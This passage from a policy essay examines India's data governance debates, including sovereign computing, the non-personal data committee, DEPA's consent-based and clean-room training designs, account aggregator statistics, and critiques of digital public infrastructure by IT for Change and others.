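Six years after the advisory, other Takshashila researchers were more favourable to keeping computing in India. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) pointed out that India's AI companies mostly rent computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A foreign government could compel these providers to disclose Indian data, and a chip shortage or natural disaster could interrupt their service. The providers also compete with their customers by selling AI models and applications, and can charge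 high fees to anyone who moves data to a rival.

Reddy and colleagues therefore called for "sovereign computing resources", meaning chips, data centres and networks under Indian control. The military, government, industry and universities would use them. To help Indian cloud companies grow, the government could offer tax breaks, subsidies and preference in public purchasing.

This alone does not contradict the 2018 position. A government can build a data centre without forcing private companies to use it, and keeping military data there falls within the narrow category that Patri and Venkataraman accepted. It also addresses the problem of American jurisdiction better than a localisation rule would, because an Indian company running the servers may not be subject to an American order.

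In 2018, Patri and Venkataraman saw stricter data localisation rules as a threat to business. Reddy and colleagues view localisation more favourably. They suggest that India use the size of its market to negotiate terms with foreign cloud companies, including on data localisation, and they count stronger localisation norms among the possible benefits of an open network of small Indian data centres. Subsidies and purchasing preferences also protect domestic industry, though more mildly than a ban on transfers. The 2024 paper is a discussion document by five authors, so it shows a difference among Takshashila researchers more clearly than a change in the institution's policy.

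Reddy and colleagues had doubts about the cost as well. A public supercomputer could become outdated as faster chips appeared, and buying chips would leave India dependent on Nvidia, whose software most AI developers use. India also lacked a reliable measure of the computing power it already had. For the time being, they favoured modest domestic computing capacity for smaller models designed for particular social or governance problems. That makes the proposal easier to reconcile with the 2018 advisory, because a modest public facility would not need to capture the data of every company in India.

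### Non-personal data

The debate over non-personal data was about whether the state could make companies share data as well as restrict where they sent it. The ministry appointed a committee under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, which published its first report in July 2020. ISAS (2020), a paper from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, traces part of the idea to a claim in the government's AI strategy that a few technology companies had gathered data that everyone else needed. The committee wanted Indian companies and public agencies to profit from data generated in India. It also wanted to prevent harm from the use of such data, as PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* notes.

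Companies above a certain size would have had to register and describe the data they held. Government bodies, startups and others could then request it for security, public benefit or economic purposes. If a company refused, a new Non-Personal Data Authority could order it to share. Raw data would be free, but companies could charge for data they had improved.

The case for forcing companies to share data is that a startup cannot recreate ten years of a large company's records, however good its product. But a company may collect less data, or spend less on making it accurate, if it has to give that data to competitors. Burman (2020), of Carnegie India, warned of a "licence-permit raj" for data, a reference to the industrial permits that India began to dismantle in 1991. He argued that the state should identify an actual problem before creating a bureaucracy to solve it.

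iSPIRT, a volunteer group from the software industry that helped to design India Stack, started from different principles. It wanted users to be in charge of their data, but it also wanted equal conditions for Indian companies and some "ring-fencing" against global data monopolies. That is closer to the committee's economic aim than to Burman's, although a user who is in charge of her data might well refuse to share it with a startup.

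Rathi, Nair and colleagues at the Centre for Internet and Society opened their comments on the draft with the government's own role in data markets. An opinion article in Business Standard explained that this mattered commercially because the proposals would let the government obtain all non-personal data and use, publish or sell it as it chose. Matthan had already raised the state's sale of data as an unresolved question in 2017. He considered the defence that buyers would see only totals for large groups, but doubted that this would remain true for long.

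In December 2020, the committee withdrew some of its earlier proposals. Its revised report, MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), no longer recommended compulsory data sharing between companies for business purposes. It focused on "high-value datasets" for the public good. Companies would have to contribute data to these, and a government body or non-profit would manage them. The report still recommended a new regulator.

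Parliament's joint committee proposed in 2021 that one law cover both personal and non-personal data, but the government withdrew the bill the next year. The DPDP Act covers only personal data and includes neither the sharing duty nor the regulator. A draft government policy from May 2022 dealt mainly with the state's own datasets and let companies choose whether to share theirs.

Matthan's point about machine learning and harmless-looking data undermines the boundary the committee relied on. A dataset that identifies nobody when a company hands it over may identify many people once the recipient combines it with another. Compulsory sharing increases this risk because it lets more bodies try to combine datasets.

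Reddy and colleagues nevertheless approved of one compulsory scheme. New York City requires ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft to disclose the date, time and location of pickups and drop-offs, so that it can understand and plan for traffic. They cited this as an example of collective ownership, which they thought suitable where data describes interactions among many users rather than one person. The rule covers one industry and serves a clear public purpose, which makes it much narrower than the committee's first proposal and closer to the revised report.

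Trip data is also a good test of Matthan's warning. In 2014 New York released records of about 173 million taxi journeys with the taxis' licence numbers disguised. The software developer Vijay Pandurangan worked out how to recover the numbers within hours, and others matched journeys to photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. A city could avoid much of this risk by collecting only hourly counts of trips between districts, which would be enough for many traffic decisions.

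## Digital public infrastructure as a model for AI

### The case for building AI on India Stack

The government's argument starts with how fast India Stack spread. NITI Aayog's *DPI@2047 for Viksit Bharat* (2026), a roadmap from the government's policy think tank, credits Aadhaar identity checks and zero-balance accounts with raising bank account ownership to 80% in eight years. The Bank for International Settlements estimated that this would otherwise have taken 47 years. UPI then let small firms offer payment apps without building a payment network. NITI Aayog wants AI companies to have the same advantage, with shared training data, affordable computing power and language tools that any of them can build on.

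Parts of this already exist. Jain (2025) describes AIKosh, a national repository that held 5,722 datasets and 251 AI models in December 2025, in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, a white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser that states it is not formal policy. Contributors to AIKosh keep control over who uses their data. A government portal also rents out more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. They rent for under ₹100 an hour each, less than half the global price Jain gives.

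The comparison with UPI is weaker for computing than for data. Millions of people can use a payment standard at once at little extra cost, but a processor that one startup is using is unavailable to others, and the government subsidises each use. Data poses a different problem because it is less uniform than money, and two hospitals may label the same scan differently. NITI Aayog proposes encouraging "data aggregators", businesses or public-interest bodies that would combine datasets and improve their quality. Jain is more cautious and would begin with directories and common ways of describing data. He warns that a badly designed system could create new bottlenecks and exclude smaller institutions.

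### A marketplace for personal data

Reddy and colleagues treat data as a competition problem in *A Pathway to AI Governance*. Large technology companies collect it in exchange for free services, then use it to build products that rivals cannot match. Users don't know what their data is worth and have few other buyers. The paper borrows a comparison with an extreme monopsony, a market in which a single buyer sets the terms.

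Its remedy is to treat individuals as the owners of the data they generate. A company would need the owner's explicit permission to acquire, exploit or sell it. The marketplace built on this principle would have four attributes:

- Control: people decide whether, how and by whom their data can be used.
- Portability: they can move it between services, for example from a fitness tracker to a doctor who wants to draw up a health plan.
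- Provenance: a record shows where a dataset came from and which AI models have used it.
- Fair access: with consent, firms can combine a person's records from phone companies, streaming services and others into one profile. Governments and large companies can publish datasets too.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this would affect business models well beyond AI, and offer it as an alternative to the status quo. They also suggest that the DPDP Act increasingly recognises users' ownership of data. This overstates the Act, which does not make data the property of users or give them a right to move it to a competitor. The marketplace would therefore need either a new law or the cooperation of companies that profit from keeping data to themselves.

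### How a borrower's bank records reach a lender

The paper's main example of individual control is DEPA, the consent-based design behind India's account aggregators. NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020) proposed it largely to help small businesses borrow, since 92% of them had no formal credit. Many had little collateral but did have digital records of their sales. A shopkeeper who wants a working capital loan would use the system as follows:

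1. She registers with an account aggregator and links her bank account.
2. The lender asks, through the aggregator, for six months of transactions. The request states the purpose, the data it covers and how long the permission lasts.
3. She approves or refuses. If she approves, she can revoke the permission later.
4. The aggregator passes her approval to the bank, which sends the encrypted records through the aggregator to the lender. The aggregator cannot read or keep them.
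5. The lender runs its credit model on the records and decides whether to lend.

This is much safer than giving the lender her banking password, which some digital lenders used to request. But the technical controls no longer apply once the lender has the records. As iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* concedes, neither the shopkeeper nor her bank can see whether the lender also uses her data to sell her other products or keeps it for longer than she allowed.

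The DPDP Act's consent managers extend the design beyond finance. Under the DPDP Rules, they must be unable to read the data they pass on and must keep records of consent for at least seven years. A consent manager could therefore know which clinics and lenders a person dealt with without seeing her diagnosis or bank balance.

Account aggregators now operate on a large scale. The industry body Sahamati reported 500 million fulfilled consents and more than 310 million linked accounts in *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). The finance ministry's Department of Financial Services had reported 284.6 million linked accounts as of the end of March. In the financial year to March 2026, lenders used the system for 36.8 million loans worth ₹3.82 lakh crore (3.82 trillion rupees), or 8.4% of retail and small-business lending by value.

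These figures show heavy use, but not how many of the loans depended on the system. New borrowers accounted for 18.2% of the loans, so most went to people who already had a credit history. Sahamati has also counted about 1,972 million consent requests, of which 493 million, or one in four, were fulfilled. The rest could include abandoned applications and technical failures as well as refusals.

### From inference to training

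The shopkeeper's loan check is inference, which means running a finished model on new data, in this case one person's records. Reddy and colleagues wrote that DEPA suits inference but not model training. They gave no reasons, but DEPA's designers have since given several.

Training a credit model might take the records of a million borrowers, and asking each of them for consent for every new model would be impractical. Those who agreed might also differ from those who did not. iSPIRT cites a Canadian stroke registry that required individual consent, where 6.9% of the patients who consented died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. Many of the sickest patients were probably too ill to consent, so the gap might be smaller among borrowers, but a lender's sample could still be skewed.

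Revoking consent is even harder. If the shopkeeper withdraws her consent after a loan check, the lender can delete her records. But if the lender has already trained a model on them, their influence is spread across the model's parameters, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without her records.

The claim about training was right for the consent-based version of DEPA, but a second version was already in development. Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, who proposed a DEPA for machine learning, date its framework to 2023, a year before the Takshashila paper. S. Krishnan, the electronics ministry's top civil servant, launched a handbook on this version, DEPA for AI training, on 31 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook is a draft for discussion. Business Standard's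 *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) puts the potential value at $500 billion by 2030.

iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* explains the technical and contractual safeguards that the new version relies on. Suppose three banks want to train a model that predicts defaults. They first sign electronic contracts that set out what the model's developer may do with their data. Each bank then uploads encrypted records to a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove which software it is running. The records are decrypted only inside the clean room, and only the trained model and its logs come out.

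A model can still memorise personal details, so the clean room can also apply differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. The method compares two training runs that differ only in whether they include the shopkeeper's records. Including them can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the probability can rise by no more than about 11%. Each use of the data adds to ε, so ten such steps could bring it to 1 and the factor to about 2.7. The banks set a limit on the total, called the "privacy budget", and training stops when it runs out. A smaller budget protects people better but usually makes the model less accurate.

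Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about the shopkeeper herself, but the model can still learn that shopkeepers in her district often repay late, and a lender can then charge her more as a result. Matthan's objection about inference therefore also applies to this version of DEPA.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. Under the DPDP Act, the shopkeeper's consent to a loan check does not cover training a model. The Act exempts research and statistical work that meets government standards, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision specific to her, but a commercial credit model may not count as research. iSPIRT accepts that developers must obtain consent where the law requires it, but in its own example, three drug companies pool trial data from patients who each agreed to share it with only one of them. The companies can no longer contact many of these patients. Pooling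 the data in a clean room would be safer, but the companies would still need a legal basis for doing so.

The best argument for a common system is that it could save years of negotiation. iSPIRT points to a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine in which 71 institutions had to work out their own legal agreements and technical connections. Standard contracts and software could make similar projects affordable for a small hospital. iSPIRT's demonstrations cover brain scans, Covid-19 and credit risk, and it listed fine-tuning large language models as a future feature. For now, the design looks better suited to the specialised models that Reddy and colleagues favoured than to general-purpose ones.

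iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* separately addresses the risk that a lender misuses bank records. The loan check runs inside a controlled environment, which protects the shopkeeper after she has consented. iSPIRT reports more than two million private inferences in the financial sector within two weeks.

### Whether people can safely sell their data

The 2020 DEPA draft assumed that individuals are the best judges of how others should use their data. Matthan had argued almost the opposite in *Beyond Consent* three years earlier. He also considered data rights inalienable, meaning that a person cannot sell them or sign them away.

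Reddy and colleagues' marketplace could address the second point if people sold only permission to use their data and kept their rights against misuse. The shopkeeper might let a company study her sales records and still be free to complain of discrimination or withdraw her permission. But a buyer would pay less for data it might have to give up, and withdrawing permission would have little effect once the buyer had trained a model on the data.

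Matthan's case against consent is more damaging to the marketplace. He thought people could not foresee the consequences of agreeing when companies could assemble profiles from many sources, as the marketplace would let them do. Payment would give people, especially poor people, another reason to agree without understanding the risk. If most of the shopkeeper's neighbours sold their data, a model could infer a good deal about her even if she refused.

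iSPIRT puts the value of one more person's data at close to zero, so individuals may be offered very little for their data and would have almost no bargaining power. It proposes "data collaboratives" that would pool data and negotiate with AI companies. This is more realistic than having each person sell their own data, but hospitals and banks would sign the contracts, and iSPIRT expects most collaboratives to be for-profit businesses. Its system could record each use of the data and distribute royalties, though the design doesn't require anyone to pay the patients or borrowers.

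Matthan later worked on a less absolute alternative to consent. In a 2021 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Saksena, Matthan and colleagues examined India's National Digital Health Mission, which planned to let hospitals, insurers and other providers exchange patients' records if the patients consented. They considered consent inadequate because others could combine the records or identify people in anonymised data. They weighed three additions to consent: duties of care on those who use the data, technical safeguards built into the system, and regulation. Each had limitations, so they recommended combining them.

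That combination tests DEPA for training better than the Rights Model alone. The clean room and the privacy budget are strong technical safeguards, and the contracts impose duties on the companies that sign them. But a patient who is not a party to the contracts may be unable to enforce those duties, and the Data Protection Board still has no members.

### Public datasets and a body to manage them

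Reddy and colleagues' proposals for public data are easier to carry out because they don't depend on millions of individual sales. They argue that data collected with taxpayers' money should be open to the public. The archives of Doordarshan and All India Radio, the state broadcasters, could improve AI tools for Indian languages. Labelled medical images from Indian patients could improve health AI, whose developers often rely on American or British datasets that may not suit India's population.

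Participants in a roundtable on the paper pointed out that opening an archive also requires someone to clean the data, agree on common standards and train staff. Reddy and colleagues therefore proposed a single body for all sectors, staffed by data scientists and cybersecurity experts. It would audit departments, plan how they prepare their data and enforce common standards. The AIKosh repository helps by giving departments a place to publish their data, but it cannot make a reluctant ministry improve its records.

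The proposed body would handle only non-personal data and anonymised personal data that poses minimal risk. This limit is sensible, but the body would have to reassess that risk whenever someone could combine new datasets with the old ones. For medical images, the body could let researchers train models in a clean room instead of publishing the files.

### The critics of digital public infrastructure

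IT for Change, a research and advocacy group in Bengaluru, argues that India's DPI has given private companies the benefits of public investment without making anyone answerable to citizens. Its *Recovering the ‘Public’ in India’s Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025) uses the term "data fee" for the personal data people must give up to get essential services. A researcher interviewed for the paper said that people who booked a vaccination through the government's portal during the pandemic automatically received a digital health ID. Poor households must also verify themselves through Aadhaar to register for the government's main health insurance scheme. Reddy and colleagues' principle that individuals should control their data offers little protection to people who would go without treatment if they refused to share it.

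People may also be excluded where participation is voluntary. In *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, an earlier paper for IT for Change, Mahindru and Mittal (2021) noted that more than 400 million Indians had no internet access and about 190 million had no bank account. They feared that lenders would treat a lack of data as a sign of bad credit. The share of new borrowers in Sahamati's figures is evidence that the system reaches some outsiders. If that share holds across all lending through the system, they have received perhaps 6.7 million loans. The share does not show whom lenders turned away or on what terms they lent.

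Mahindru and Mittal also expected consent to become compulsory in practice. They compared DEPA to FASTag, India's electronic toll system, which was voluntary when it began in 2014 and mandatory by 2021. That has not happened with account aggregators, since more than 90% of retail and small-business lending by value still takes place without them. The risk will grow if lenders stop offering a way to apply without an account aggregator.

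Their warning about self-regulation was more accurate. They wanted an independent regulator to guide and protect customers, and opposed leaving supervision of aggregators to an industry body. The Reserve Bank of India's *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2026) gave that role to Sahamati, an industry body that also promotes the system. The Reserve Bank still licenses the aggregators, so Sahamati is not their only supervisor.

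Accountability is also weak when the government makes policy on DPI. In its 2020 draft, NITI Aayog thanked iSPIRT's team for preparing the document. The expert council for the 2026 roadmap had three members, including Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, and Pramod Varma, its chief architect. They know the systems better than almost anyone, but they are unlikely to be the first to question whether DPI is the right approach.

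Farming shows how these problems could affect AI. The central government's Agri Stack links a farmer's ID to records of land, crop insurance and weather, and the government signed agreements with companies including Microsoft and Amazon. IT for Change objects that the government barely consulted farmers. It rates Telangana's agricultural data exchange more highly because farmers there can restrict sharing of their data and ask for its deletion. But the state alone decides which companies may use the pooled data, and IT for Change worries that lenders could use it to target farmers in debt. This is a prediction about a new system, but it is plausible because most farming households in Telangana already struggle with loans.

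The same links could make surveillance easier. DEPA offers some protection because it has no central store of data, but a common ID lets an agency match records held in different places. Once the DPDP Act's exemptions take effect, the government could free that agency from the Act altogether. Reddy and colleagues themselves warned that AI could help a state monitor its citizens and suppress dissent.

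Takshashila's researchers come closest to agreeing with the critics on concentration. In 2024 People+AI, an initiative of the non-profit EkStep Foundation, launched Open Cloud Compute, a network for renting computing power from many small data centres. Reddy and colleagues thought it could lower costs and reduce dependence on the large cloud companies. They also feared that whoever ran it would behave like the National Payments Corporation, which has a monopoly over UPI and limits the transactions each app can handle. They considered such limits misguided, but were also concerned that Google Pay and PhonePe dominate UPI, the problem the limits are meant to solve.

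Smriti Parsheera, writing in 2024 for CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, calls such operators "alt big tech". They control technical standards and market access much as large technology companies do, but with the state's backing. The Reserve Bank began planning a rival to the Payments Corporation in 2019 but had not acted on the plan five years later. The Corporation is also outside the Right to Information Act, so citizens cannot use that law to find out how it makes decisions. An operator that allocated scarce processors or access to health data would have even more discretion, because it would have to choose between applicants.

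IT for Change would have India keep DPI but add a "citizen data statement", similar to a bank statement, that lists every use of a person's data, and public offices where people without smartphones could get access and make complaints. It would also attach licence conditions to shared data to stop a few companies from taking most of the value. DEPA's electronic contracts could enforce these conditions automatically, but farmers and patients would need a say in writing them.
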